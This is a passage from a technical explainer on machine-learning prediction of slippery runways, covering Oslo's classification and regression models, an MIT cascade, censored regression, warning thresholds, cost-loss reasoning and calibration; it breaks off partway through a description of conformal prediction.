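At Oslo, 3.72% of landings were friction-limited, and 69.3% of those had a coefficient of 0.15 or less. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all landings that were slippery, 2.57%. For a single landing, a model would estimate both probabilities from the weather and the runway report.

The formula assumes that ordinary landings never took place on a runway with friction of *c* or less. Without that assumption, it needs a second term:

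P(not friction-limited) × P(*F* ≤ *c*, given not friction-limited)

The size of this term is unknown, but it could matter a lot because there are so many ordinary landings. If the available friction was 0.15 or less in 2% of them, Oslo would have about 3,900 more slippery landings, and the slippery share of all landings would rise from 2.6% to 4.5%.

In a hurdle model, an error in one part changes the combined probability without hiding the other part. If the model puts the chance of a friction-limited landing at 4% instead of 40%, the combined probability is a tenth of what it should be, but the user can still see that such a landing would be very slippery. Errors in the same direction compound, so if each part is 20% too low, the product is 36% too low.

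American storm forecasters adopted a two-part format in 2026. The National Weather Service's *Upcoming Changes to Storm Prediction Center (SPC) Day 1, 2, and 3* (2026) announced three "conditional intensity groups", which indicate how intense tornadoes, hail or wind would be if they occurred. The forecasters also publish the overall probability of each intensity, such as hail of at least 2 inches, so readers do not have to calculate it themselves. For example, a 30% chance of severe hail and a 20% chance that any severe hail reaches 2 inches would give an overall probability of 6%.

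Oslo's two models do not fit the hurdle formula. The formula requires the probability that a landing will be friction-limited, but the classification model's probability already includes the 0.15 limit. Multiplying it by the share of friction-limited landings at or below 0.15 applies the same limit twice. Across all the Oslo landings, the result would be 2.57% × 69.3% = 1.8%, almost a third too low.

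The researchers could fix this by training the classification model to predict all 7,452 friction-limited landings, or by training the regression model on only the 5,163 slippery ones. Changing the classification model would waste less data. Travnik and Hansman predicted friction-limited landings this way in an earlier version of their own model. In either case, the regression model would also have to give probabilities, because one can't tell from an estimate of 0.12 alone how likely the friction is to be 0.10 or less.

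The percentage on Oslo's proposed screen would not work in the formula either, because Midtfjord and colleagues rescale the probabilities so that the average, about 2.5%, appears as 50%. Their example screen for the west runway on 8 February 2018 shows 60%, which does not mean that six in ten such landings would be slippery.

### Selection bias

If an airport uses the regression model's estimate for every landing, not only friction-limited ones, the estimates will have selection bias, because landings in general differ systematically from the ones used to train the model.

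The bias can arise even in weather that is common in the training data, because landings become friction-limited more easily when less friction is available. Suppose ten aircraft land in weather that looks identical in the data, but differences that the sensors miss make the available friction 0.10 for five of them and 0.20 for the other five. Every pilot brakes hard enough to need 0.15. Only the five landings at 0.10 become friction-limited, so the regression model learns to predict 0.10 for this weather, although the average available friction is 0.15. The prediction is correct for the friction-limited landings but too low for the runway in general.

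The classification model has the opposite bias, because it treats every ordinary landing as non-slippery. If all ten pilots had braked gently and needed only 0.08, none of the landings would have counted as slippery. The two biases affect different outputs, so they do not cancel out. A user could see a probability of slipperiness that is too low beside a friction estimate that is also too low.

### A cascade of six classifiers

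Travnik and Hansman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predict a runway condition code instead of estimating the friction coefficient. Their system uses a cascade, a series of classification models that run one after another.

Aviation Safety Technologies supplied data on 4.9 million landings by US airlines between February 2017 and June 2019. Its proprietary software gave each friction-limited landing a code from 0 to 5, depending on how severe the lack of friction was, and gave all other landings a 6. Travnik and Hansman had runway data for 4.78 million of the landings, of which 7,234 were friction-limited, or about one in 660, compared with one in 27 in the Oslo winters. A 6 in these data means only that the landing was not friction-limited, not that the surface was dry, as it would in a runway report. The cascade therefore relies on the same assumption about ordinary landings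 as the Oslo classification model.

The inputs are the weather, the aircraft type and fixed features of the runway, such as its length, slope and surface. The weather inputs include total precipitation over periods from 15 minutes to a day. The researchers left out runway contamination and the aircraft's speed and weight so that the cascade could run on a weather forecast, but they trained and tested it on observed weather. Trávník (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Predicting and Understanding Braking Conditions of Aircraft Landings*, found that humidity, temperature, precipitation and aircraft type influenced the predictions most. The influence of aircraft type suggests that the cascade, like Oslo's classification model, predicts both the state of the surface and how a landing will go.

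Each of the six models makes one yes-or-no prediction. The first model predicts whether the code is 0. If the prediction is yes, the landing gets a 0. If not, the next model predicts whether the code is 1 or lower, and so on up to 5. A landing gets a 6 if all six predictions are no.

This arrangement makes it hard to miss a very slippery landing completely. If the true code is 0 and the first model misses it, the second can still give the landing a 1, which is a small error. With a hard gate, a single miss hides the hazard. But the cascade's six chances to catch it are not independent, because all the models use the same inputs, and weather that causes errors in one will often cause errors in the rest. The cascade also cannot correct a false alarm by an early model. Travnik and Hansman note that the first model gives a 0 to some landings whose true code is 5.

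The first model also had the least to learn from, because only 122 of the almost three million landings in its training data were coded 0. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did better than XGBoost on this question. The researchers kept XGBoost for all six models because mixing methods would have complicated the system for little gain.

### How the cascade sets its thresholds

Friction-limited landings are so rare in these data that the predicted probabilities are nearly always tiny, and a threshold of 50% would produce almost no codes below 6. The six thresholds also depend on each other. If the first model answers yes too often, few landings reach the later ones. Travnik and Hansman therefore set the thresholds in order, using landings held back from training:

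1. They choose the share of all landings that should get a code below 6.
2. They divide this share among the codes 0 to 5 in the same proportions as in the real friction-limited landings.
3. For each model, they start with a very high threshold and lower it until the model answers yes for the required number of landings.
4. They remove those landings and repeat the process with the next model.

The share they chose was 7.5%. For one million landings, it gives these targets:

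| Code | Share of friction-limited landings | Landings that should get this code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 2,100 |
| 1 | 15.5% | 11,625 |
| 2 | 14.2% | 10,650 |
| 3 | 30.0% | 22,500 |
| 4 | 30.2% | 22,650 |
| 5 | 7.3% | 5,475 |

The procedure gets the overall proportions right, but the individual codes can still be wrong. If the cascade swapped the codes of two landings, the table would look the same.

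Travnik and Hansman chose 7.5% because at that share, the codes that were too high were off by as much in total as the codes that were too low. They calculated this balance only for friction-limited landings, so false alarms on ordinary landings did not count. A million landings include only about 1,500 friction-limited ones, so at least 98% of the codes below 6 go to ordinary landings. The balance also treats both types of error as equally bad, although only a code that is too high could lead a pilot to land on a dangerously slippery runway. They point out that a user could choose a different share or assign a weight to each type of error.

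### The test on past excursions

Travnik and Hansman also tried the cascade on 30 landings between 2008 and 2013 in which an aircraft left the runway. They took most of the cases from *The Aviation Herald*, a website that reports on accidents and incidents. Ten of the 30 landings were confirmed to have involved a slippery runway or braking limited by friction. The cascade gave all ten a code of 2 or lower, meaning "medium to poor" braking or worse.

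This result is unlikely to be luck, since the thresholds give such low codes to only about 2.4% of all landings. But the test included no safe landings. Runway excursions often happen in heavy rain or snow, and the cascade may give a code of 2 or lower to most landings in such weather, including safe ones. A more informative test would add safe landings at the same airports in similar weather.

The cascade also gave a 2 or lower to nine of the other 20 excursions. One was the Air India Express accident at Mangalore in May 2010, which got a 1 although the researchers had classified it as pilot error. Some of the nine may be false alarms, and others may have involved a slippery runway that the accident report did not mention.

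The researchers had to fill some gaps in the data. In a few cases the nearest weather report was more than an hour from the time of the accident. When they did not know the runway's condition, they assumed it was good and that the runway had no grooves or other surface treatment. Only two of the 30 excursions took place in the United States, and two of the aircraft were Boeing 737-300s, a type that was not in the training data.

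In November 2012, an aircraft left the runway at Quito, Ecuador, after landing in heavy rain, but the cascade gave the landing a 6. The airport was at 9,230 feet, almost 2,000 feet above the highest airport in the training data. Travnik and Hansman think the cascade probably could not extrapolate to that altitude.

### One regression for all landings

A single regression can use ordinary landings without assuming that they were safe. If a pilot used a friction coefficient of 0.08 without reaching the limit, the available friction was at least 0.08. Statisticians call this a censored observation, because only a lower bound is known. The usual methods come from medical studies, in which patients may drop out before researchers learn how long they survived. Midtfjord and colleagues replaced survival time with friction in their 2022 paper.

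For each landing, the model predicts a distribution of possible friction values. The standard way to fit it is to maximize the product, over all landings, of

*f*(*t*)^*δ* · *S*(*t*)^(1−*δ*)

where *t* is the friction used, *δ* is 1 for a friction-limited landing and 0 for an ordinary one, *f*(*t*) is the predicted density at *t*, and *S*(*t*) is the predicted probability that the available friction is above *t*. A friction-limited landing at 0.08 therefore pulls the prediction towards 0.08. An ordinary landing at 0.08 only pushes it upwards, since the formula favours any distribution that lies mostly above 0.08.

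This formula assumes independent censoring, meaning that among landings with the same inputs, the friction at which censoring would occur is unrelated to the friction available. Temperature can affect both without violating this assumption, because it is one of the inputs. The assumption fails if something outside the inputs affects both, such as a patch of ice that the pilot can see but the sensors cannot detect. Midtfjord and colleagues consider dependent censoring likely, because many of the same conditions determine both the friction and whether a landing becomes friction-limited, and the inputs are unlikely to capture all of them.

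Their method, Clayton-boost, models the dependence with a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. Let *a* be the probability that the available friction is above a certain value, and *b* the probability that the censoring level is above a certain value. The Clayton copula gives the probability that both are true:

*C*(*a*, *b*) = (*a*^(−*θ*) + *b*^(−*θ*) − 1)^(−1/*θ*)

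The parameter *θ* sets the strength of the dependence. If *a* and *b* are both 50% and *θ* is close to 0, the two are independent and the joint probability is 25%. With *θ* = 3, it is 41%. In this version of the copula, the dependence is strongest at high values. Midtfjord and colleagues consider this suitable for runways because nearly all the censoring happens when friction is high. They turned the resulting formula into a loss function for XGBoost.

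Each landing shows either the available friction or the censoring level, never both, so the dependence between them can't be measured directly. The researchers had to assume the form of the copula and find *θ* by trying different values. Their loss function also uses the same trees to predict the centre of both distributions. This is a strong simplification for a dry runway, where the available friction is far above what most pilots need.

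They first tested Clayton-boost on simulated data, for which they knew the true values. With moderate dependence, it had the smallest average error of the four methods once about 40% of the cases were censored. The methods that assume independence predicted values that were too high, and more so as censoring increased. Clayton-boost also had the smallest errors when the data came from two other types of copula, but a standard survival model did better when there was no dependence.

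The runway test used 15,154 landings at Oslo Airport in the winter of 2017/18, and 95% of them were censored. The ranking score is the share of comparable pairs of landings that the model ordered correctly.

| Method | Average error in friction coefficient | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton-boost | 0.047 | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees, assuming independence | 0.356 | 0.838 |
| Linear survival model, assuming independence | 1.148 | 0.835 |

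The methods that assume independence are too inaccurate to be useful for estimating friction. Anything above 0.20 counts as good braking, so an average error of 0.356 is larger than the whole range from nil to good. These methods overestimated friction most on the slipperiest runways, where such a mistake is most dangerous. Clayton-boost also overestimated friction, but by much less and mainly at higher friction. However, it was worse at ranking landings, which a warning system needs to do to separate the slipperiest landings from the rest. The ranking scores are uncertain, since heavy or dependent censoring can distort them.

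Clayton-boost's error of 0.047 is still nearly twice the 0.0254 of the ordinary Oslo regression model, which ignores censored landings. The comparison is not quite fair because the ordinary model had ten winters of data and 151 inputs, while Clayton-boost had one winter and 106. Both errors were also measured only on friction-limited landings, the kind the ordinary model is designed for. Clayton-boost could have an advantage on the other 95% of landings, but those have no true value to check its predictions against.

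## Where to set the warning threshold

A lower warning threshold catches more slippery landings but adds false alarms. Midtfjord and colleagues consider misses more serious than false alarms because a pilot who gets no warning may have an accident. They add that people may stop taking a system seriously if it warns too often. The right threshold depends on how common slippery runways are and on the consequences of each type of error.

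### Why most warnings are false

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. At Oslo, the classification model gave 4,740 correct warnings and 28,863 false ones, so its precision was 14%.

| Method | Warnings | Precision | Slippery share of landings without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 24,685 | 16% | 0.66% |
| Classification model | 33,603 | 14% | 0.25% |
| Runway model | 50,872 | 8% | 0.84% |
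| Scenario model | 83,117 | 5% | 0.80% |

The main reason for the low precision is the base rate. Oslo had 38 non-slippery landings for every slippery one. The classification model warned before 92% of the slippery landings and 15% of the others, so a warning was about six times as likely before a slippery landing. The odds change accordingly:

odds after a warning = odds before × sensitivity/(1 − specificity)

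A warning raises the odds that a landing is slippery from 1:38 to about 1:6, so there are about six false warnings for every correct one. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 41% if a tenth of landings were slippery and 86% if half were.

For half of the warnings at Oslo to be right, a warning would have to be 38 times as likely before a slippery landing as before any other landing. At the inspectors' sensitivity of 0.78, that would require a specificity of 98%. The classification model has a specificity of 94% at that sensitivity, so its precision, the share of its warnings that are right, is about 25%. The inspectors have higher precision in the table because of where the researchers set the model's threshold.

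The 14% is an average over ten winters, including many dry days. Slippery landings are more common during snowfall, so a warning then is more likely to be right. The gain is probably smaller than the formula suggests, because snow makes non-slippery landings harder to tell from slippery ones.

The two older models may do better in practice than in this comparison. Midtfjord and colleagues had no reliable data on how much of the runway was contaminated, so they left out the runway model's rule that braking is good when coverage is below 10%. This may have added false warnings on nearly clean runways. They also tested the 2012 version of the scenario model. They report that Huseby and Rabbe showed in 2018 that they could improve it by using weather and flight data to balance misses against false alarms. The limits in each scenario work like warning thresholds. For example, if the snow scenario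 required a humidity of 90% instead of 85%, it would give fewer false warnings but could miss more slippery runways.

The base rate is much lower in the American landings that Travnik and Hansman used to build their cascade. Only about 0.15% of these landings were friction-limited, but the cascade gives 7.5% of them a code below 6. Even if that 7.5% included every friction-limited landing, the cascade's precision would be only about 2% (0.15/7.5).

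The same limit applies to the lowest codes, because the cascade keeps the codes in their original proportions. It assigns a code of 2 or lower to about 2.4% of landings, but only 0.05% of landings had such a code. A false 5 does little harm because a 5 still means good braking, but a false 0 could stop traffic for no reason.

### False alarms that may have been right

Some of Oslo's 28,863 false warnings may have been right, because the available friction is known only for friction-limited landings. Only 2,289 of the non-slippery landings were friction-limited, so at least 26,574 of the false warnings came before landings where the available friction is unknown. The precision would be 22% if one in ten of those landings were on a runway with a friction coefficient of 0.15 or less, and 34% if one in four were.

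The number of misses could also be too low. Suppose one in ten of those warnings was right, and one in 200 of the landings counted as non-slippery and given no warning was actually on a slippery runway. That would add 832 misses and lower the model's sensitivity from 92% to about 85%.

Collision warnings raise a similar problem. Carpenter and Kuchar (1997), in *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, simulated alerts for aircraft landing on parallel runways. In more than 80% of the unnecessary alerts, the aircraft would have passed within 1,000 feet of each other, so the researchers suggest that these alerts may have been justified. A warning before a landing with a coefficient of 0.16 is comparable, since the grip was barely above the limit for "slippery".

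False alarms become even harder to count once people act on the warnings. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) defines a false alarm as an alert that was not needed to prevent the hazard. After an alert, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The Oslo test avoided this problem because the researchers ran the model on past landings, and no one had acted on its warnings.

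In daily use, staff might respond to a correct warning by sweeping the runway. The next aircraft would then land normally, and the warning would look like a false alarm in the records. An airport that used such records to adjust its threshold could set it too high. Inspecting the surface before sweeping it would give a better record.

Winder and Kuchar also distinguish false alarms from alerts that people believe were wrong. A pilot may accept a false alarm as reasonable, or dismiss an alert that was needed. Winder and Kuchar expect people to lose confidence in a system as more of its alerts seem wrong, whether or not they were.

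### The cost rule

Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm and *L* the cost of a miss, and let *p* be the probability that the runway is slippery. Giving a warning then costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and giving none costs *pL*. A warning is the cheaper choice if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If a false alarm causes a loss of 10 and a miss causes a loss of 190, the warning threshold is 10/(10 + 190), or 5%. Suppose the probability of a slippery runway is 8% on 100 occasions. Warning every time would produce 92 false alarms and a total loss of 920, while never warning would produce eight misses and a total loss of 1,520.

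Meteorologists use a version of this rule called the cost-loss model. Richardson uses it in *Predictability and Economic Value* to show how probability forecasts can support yes-or-no decisions. In this version, *K* is the cost of protection, which the user pays whether or not the bad weather comes, and *M* is the loss if it comes and the user is unprotected. Protection is worthwhile if *p* is above *K*/*M*.

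The two rules are equivalent. Needless protection wastes *K*, so *C* = *K*. Going without protection in bad weather loses *M* but saves *K*, so *L* = *M* − *K*. The threshold *C*/(*C* + *L*) is therefore *K*/*M*.

A missed warning costs much less on average than an accident, because most slippery landings end safely. Suppose one in 50,000 slippery landings without a warning ends in a runway overrun that costs 500 million kroner. A miss then costs 10,000 kroner on average. If a false alarm leads to an extra 500-kroner inspection, the threshold should be 500/10,500, or about 5%.

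The rule assumes that a warning leads to action and that the action works. If sweeping prevents only half of the loss, the threshold for sweeping doubles. The stated probabilities must also be accurate. On a related point, *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) argues that studies of forecasts' economic value count costs but ignore decision calibration, which is roughly whether the losses users expect from a forecast match the losses they incur.

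### What Oslo's threshold implies

Midtfjord and colleagues based their threshold of 0.0257 on the base rate, not on costs, and noted that users could change it. But any threshold implies a ratio of costs:

*L*/*C* = (1 − 0.0257)/0.0257 ≈ 38

An airport that uses this threshold treats a miss as about 38 times as bad as a false alarm. There are 38 non-slippery landings for every slippery one, so this gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity.

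There is no reason to expect the harm of a miss, relative to a false alarm, to depend on the base rate. At an airport with twice as many slippery landings, the same method would weight a miss only about 18 times as heavily as a false alarm, although an overrun there would be just as bad.

The table compares total costs at Oslo for three cost ratios. Each false alarm costs 1, and the classification model's threshold stays at 2.57%.

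| Cost of a miss | Never warning | Always warning | Classification model | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,815 | 195,345 | 30,978 | 26,464 |
| 38 | 196,194 | 195,345 | 44,937 | 64,645 |
| 500 | 2,581,500 | 195,345 | 240,363 | 599,179 |

With its published threshold, the model costs less than either never warning or warning before every landing only if a miss costs between about 6 and 394 times as much as a false alarm. At a ratio of 5, never warning would be the cheapest of the three, and at a ratio of 500, always warning would be. Outside that range, the airport should change the threshold before it gives up on the model. The cost rule gives a threshold of 17% for a ratio of 5 and 0.2% for a ratio of 500. Richardson likewise finds that the value of the same forecast varies between users.

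Travnik and Hansman mention other ways to choose a threshold, such as setting a minimum sensitivity or a maximum rate of false alarms. An airport might find these easier because it doesn't have to put a price on an overrun, but they also imply a cost ratio. They cite the psychologist John Swets for a method that uses the ROC curve, which plots the sensitivity against the share of non-slippery cases that get a false warning. The best threshold is at the point where the slope of the curve is

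[(1 − *b*)/*b*] × (*C*/*L*)

where *b* is the base rate. With Oslo's implied costs, this is 38 × 1/38 = 1. At that point, lowering the threshold slightly adds as many percentage points of false warnings as of sensitivity. If a miss were twice as costly, the best slope would be 0.5, and the airport should accept two more points of false warnings for each extra point of sensitivity.

### Warnings that come too late

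A correct warning is useful only if someone still has time to act. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, therefore plots the system operating characteristic, a curve that shows the trade-off between unnecessary alerts and collisions. Its calculation includes how the vehicle moves and how people respond.

In *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, Hansman illustrates the method with a braking car. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second, is 90 metres from an obstacle and needs 60 metres to brake, so an alert at that moment gives the driver one second to react. Among the reaction times Hansman uses, the most common is 1.07 seconds and many are longer, so most drivers would brake too late, even though the alert would count as correct on an ROC curve.

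Hansman considers an ROC curve sufficient for faults inside an aircraft, such as low oil pressure, but not for outside threats such as traffic, terrain and weather. Slippery runways are an outside threat. Oslo's sensitivity of 92% includes any warning based on the weather at the time of landing, even a warning that first appeared too late for staff to sweep the runway. The share of slippery landings that the system could have prevented is therefore probably lower.

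Winder and Kuchar describe three approaches to deciding when to alert, using parallel landings as their example:

- **Departure from normal:** The Precision Runway Monitor alerts controllers when an aircraft enters a forbidden strip between the two approach paths.
- **Predicted hazard:** A NASA system projects the paths of both aircraft and alerts the pilots if they could come too close.
- **Loss of a safe way out:** A system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculates the risk of a collision during an evasive turn and climb. It alerts the pilots when that risk reaches one in 1,000.

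Oslo's classification model predicts the hazard. A system based on the last approach would also consider how long it takes to treat the runway, or whether an approaching aircraft has enough fuel to go elsewhere, and would warn before those options ran out. The disadvantage is less control over false alarms, because an option can run out even when there is no hazard. Winder and Kuchar think none of the three approaches is likely to be sufficient by itself.

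A threshold based on a calculated risk also has to be tested. Carpenter and Kuchar designed the MIT system to allow one accident per 1,000 dangerous deviations that triggered an alert. In simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, the rate was about one in 250. In simulations where the altitudes could differ, adding altitude to the alerting rules cut unnecessary alerts by almost 40% without more collisions. Better information, unlike a change in threshold, can reduce one type of error without increasing the other.

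### A threshold for each action

An airport can respond to a warning by inspecting the runway, treating it, lowering its condition code or closing it. A needless inspection costs much less than a needless closure, so the airport needs a lower threshold for inspecting than for closing. With a single low threshold, it would close the runway far too often, and with a single high one, it would often inspect too late to treat the runway.

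The actions also address different hazards. A runway with a coefficient of 0.14 counts as slippery at Oslo but can usually stay open, so even a 95% probability that a runway is slippery is not enough to justify closing it. To decide on closure, the airport needs the probability that the coefficient is much lower, such as 0.05 or less.

The table uses invented costs and the formula *K*/*M*, where *K* is the cost of the action and *M* is the average loss it would prevent if the hazard were present.

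| Action | Hazard | *K* | *M* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Coefficient of 0.15 or less | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Treat | Coefficient of 0.15 or less | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Lower the code | Braking worse than the published code | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Close | Coefficient of 0.05 or less | 200 | 2,000 | 10% |

Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance that the friction coefficient is 0.15 or less, a 15% chance that braking is worse than the published code, and a 2% chance that the coefficient is 0.05 or less. The airport should inspect and treat the runway, but the forecast alone does not justify lowering the code or closing the runway. If rain then falls on the ice and raises the chance of a coefficient of 0.05 or less to 12%, the airport should close the runway. Closing has a lower threshold than changing the code because the hazard is far more serious, but forecasts would reach it less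 often because such low friction is rare.

These consequences depend on the situation. Closing one of Oslo's two runways on a quiet night disrupts less traffic than closing the only runway at another airport during the morning rush. Aircraft makers already allow for such differences. Hansman notes that aircraft suppress engine-fire alerts during takeoff, when a false alarm is especially harmful. Terrain warning systems also use different alerts for different levels of urgency, so pilots hear "caution, terrain" about 45 seconds before a predicted collision and an order to pull up at about 22 seconds.

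Minneapolis–Saint Paul International Airport has tried a separate alert for closures. In 2017, it hired NCAR, which also developed the icing maps, to automate the recording of runway friction and relate the friction data to closure times. The resulting prototype, described in NCAR's *Runway Friction and Closure Prediction System (RFCPS)*, forecasts friction values and closure alerts up to six hours ahead in 15-minute steps.

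Using the actions in sequence can also reduce the harm from false alarms. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares discusses tiered systems for detecting threats such as bombs, in which a second check follows the first alarm. An airport could set a low threshold for sending out an inspector, then use the inspector's findings to decide whether to take a more expensive step.

With Oslo's figures, the odds that a landing will be slippery are about 1 to 6 after the model warns. An inspector's warning is about seven times as likely before a slippery landing as before any other, so if both warn, the odds rise to about 1.2 to 1, a precision of 55%. But if the airport acted only when both warned, it would catch just 71% of slippery landings. Both percentages assume that the model and the inspector make independent errors, which is unlikely because the model uses the inspectors' reports.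 Both percentages might be higher with a new inspection, since the published reports in the Oslo data were often hours old.

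## Calculating how uncertain the two predictions are

A warning threshold of 5% makes sense only if about one in 20 landings with that predicted probability is slippery. To decide on closure, an airport also needs to know how far the friction could fall below the estimate. Midtfjord and colleagues report average errors and an area under the curve for the Oslo models, but no calibration curve, Brier score or prediction intervals. Their published figures are enough for a rough calculation of the uncertainty.

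### Where the uncertainty comes from

Friction can differ between two landings in the same recorded weather. One aircraft may brake on a patch of ice that the other misses, or its tires may be more worn. Statisticians call this chance variation aleatoric uncertainty. Recording the same inputs for more landings would not reduce it, although adding a new input, such as traffic, might.

Sensor errors affect the friction values that the models learn from. *Aircraft Performance in Slippery Runway Conditions* (Cheng, van Es and colleagues, 2015) simulated a regional jet that estimates friction from its own sensors. With realistic sensor errors, the estimate was accurate to about ±5%, provided that thrust, weight and drag were known fairly precisely. Each 1% of error in those quantities added at least 1% to the estimate's error. For a friction coefficient of 0.12, 5% is 0.006, much less than the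 Oslo regression model's average error of 0.0254. Sensor noise alone therefore probably explains little of that error, but a wrong value for thrust could explain more.

The acceptable sensor error depends on the reporting scale. *Uncertainty Limits for an Aircraft Based Runway Friction Assessment Method* (Campbell and Cheng, 2016) derives limits from how finely the scale divides friction, the bias in the calculated forces and the desired confidence. On the Oslo scale, "poor" covers friction coefficients from 0.05 to 0.075. A coefficient in the middle of that range stays in the right grade if the error is below 0.0125, or 20%, but near a boundary even a 1% error can change the grade.

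A constant bias is harder to detect than noise. If Boeing's performance model made every coefficient 0.01 too high, the predictions would also be 0.01 too high. The measured error would stay the same, because the coefficients for the test landings would have the same bias.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. One way to estimate it is to train the model many times on random selections of landings and compare the predictions, which should differ most in rare weather. Agreement does not prove that the predictions are right, because every version of the model could make the same mistake. For example, a decision tree treats −30 °C like the coldest weather in its training data. *Delay-SDE-net* (Eggen and Midtfjord, 2023) describes a time-series model with separate neural networks for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Oslo's boosted trees do not output these separate estimates.

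Predicting a runway's condition in advance adds uncertainty about the weather. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, predicted ice on South Korean expressways from weather station data. The area under the curve fell from 0.905 one hour ahead to 0.860 at six hours and 0.817 at twelve. Adding weather data from the surrounding area removed some of this uncertainty, cutting false alarms in the six-hour predictions from 3.57 to 1.17 per station per day with sensitivity held at 80%.

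The Oslo models were trained on measured weather, so they would treat a forecast of −1 °C as certain. One remedy is to run the classification model on many possible forecasts and average the results. Suppose three of ten equally likely forecasts predict freezing rain, for which the model gives a 40% chance of a slippery runway, and the other seven predict dry weather, for which it gives 2%. The average is about 13%, whereas using only the most likely weather would give 2%. *Valid Prediction Intervals for Weather Forecasting with Conformal Prediction* (Mortier, Decancq and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range around the weather forecast itself.

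The variances of independent errors add up. If the standard deviation is 0.028 from chance variation, 0.015 from too little data and 0.010 from sensor error, the total is √(0.028² + 0.015² + 0.010²) = 0.033. Perfect sensors would only lower the total to 0.032.

Separating the sources also helps users decide what to do. An inspection can make up for a lack of data on rare weather, and waiting can reduce forecast uncertainty, but only a safety margin protects against chance variation. For docking with a tanker aircraft, *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) similarly calculates one margin for errors in the estimated position and another for operational uncertainty.

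### Checking the probabilities

A classification model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event happens. To check this, researchers group past landings by predicted probability and calculate what share of each group took place on slippery runways. A reliability diagram plots the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and that share on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, all points lie on the diagonal.

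The table shows an invented model tested on 1,000 landings, 50 of them slippery.

| Predicted probability | Landings | Slippery | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| 10% | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| 60% | 50 | 24 | 48% |

The last point lies below the diagonal, so the model seems to overestimate high probabilities. But high probabilities are rare, which makes them the hardest to check. This group has only 50 landings, and even if the predicted 60% were correct, there would be a 6% chance of 24 or fewer slippery landings.

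Oslo's area under the curve of 0.948 shows that the model ranks landings well, but this score does not measure calibration, which is whether the model's percentages are right. Dividing every probability by ten would leave the score unchanged, because the landings would stay in the same order.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a slippery landing and 0 otherwise:

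Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ(*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better, and the invented model scores 0.037. Rare events make the score look good automatically. Someone who gave every Oslo landing the base rate of 2.57% would score 0.0257 × 0.9743 = 0.025 without knowing anything about the weather. The Brier skill score corrects for this:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score)/(Brier score of the base rate)

In the invented example, always predicting the base rate of 5% gives a score of 0.0475, so the model's skill is 0.22. Perfect predictions would have a skill of 1.

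A model can rank cases well and still have little skill. Yi and Seo's model using only local station data had an area under the curve of 0.885 three hours ahead but a skill score of 0.041. Icing occurred in 0.88% of cases, which makes it hard to give any single case a high probability. The Oslo model could have a similar gap between the two scores, although its base rate is about three times as high.

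Recalibration corrects the probabilities without retraining the model. Platt scaling converts the model's score *f* to a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*Af* + *B*))), where *A* and *B* are chosen to fit landings held back from training. Isotonic regression fits a step curve that never falls as the predicted probability rises. It is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more data. In the invented example, changing the 10% predictions to 12% and the 60% predictions to 48% would raise the skill from 0.22 to 0.24 on the same landings. The improvement on new landings would probably be smaller.

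### Why reweighting spoils the probabilities

When slippery landings are rare, developers often give them extra weight in training so that the model does not ignore them. If each slippery landing counts *w* times, a model that fits the data well predicts odds that are *w* times too high. With a weight of 38, a true probability of 2.57% is predicted as 50%, and 10% as 81%.

The ranking stays roughly the same, so the area under the curve does not reveal the problem. The cost rule from the previous section, however, would go badly wrong. A warning threshold of 5% on the reweighted scale corresponds to a true probability of only 0.14%. If the developers know the weight, they can convert a reweighted probability *q* back:

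*p* = *q*/[*q* + *w*(1 − *q*)]

Travnik and Hansman, like the Oslo researchers, lowered the warning threshold instead, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This avoids one common cause of bad calibration, though others may remain.

### Quantile regression

The Oslo regression model predicts an average, but an airport also needs to know how low the friction could be. Quantile regression can estimate, for example, the 5% quantile, the value that the friction falls below in only one of 20 landings in similar conditions. For an actual value *y* and a predicted quantile *q*, the loss is

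- *τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*
- (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*

where *τ* is the chosen quantile, here 0.05. Suppose the model predicts 0.08. If the actual coefficient is 0.10, the loss is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If it is 0.06, the loss is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. Overestimates cost 19 times as much as underestimates, so training pushes the prediction down until only about 5% of the actual values fall below it. A second model for the 95% quantile gives the upper end of a 90% interval.

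*Forecasting Arctic Temperatures With Quantile Machine Learning* (Berk, 2025) uses boosted trees with this loss to predict the temperature at Svalbard Airport two weeks ahead. Thaws were the main concern, so Berk chose the 60% quantile, which penalizes underestimates 1.5 times as heavily as overestimates.

Midtfjord and colleagues ruled out the median loss, which is the quantile loss for *τ* = 0.5, because XGBoost uses the curvature of the loss and this loss consists of two straight lines meeting at a corner. This obstacle no longer applies, since XGBoost has included a quantile loss since version 2.0, released in 2023.

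Quantile regression does not guarantee that 90% of new landings will fall inside the interval. The predicted quantiles can be wrong, especially where the training data contain few similar landings.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set the width of the interval. It works with any regression model and does not assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

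1. Train the model on some of the landings.
2. Use it to predict the friction in other landings, the calibration set, and calculate the size of each error.
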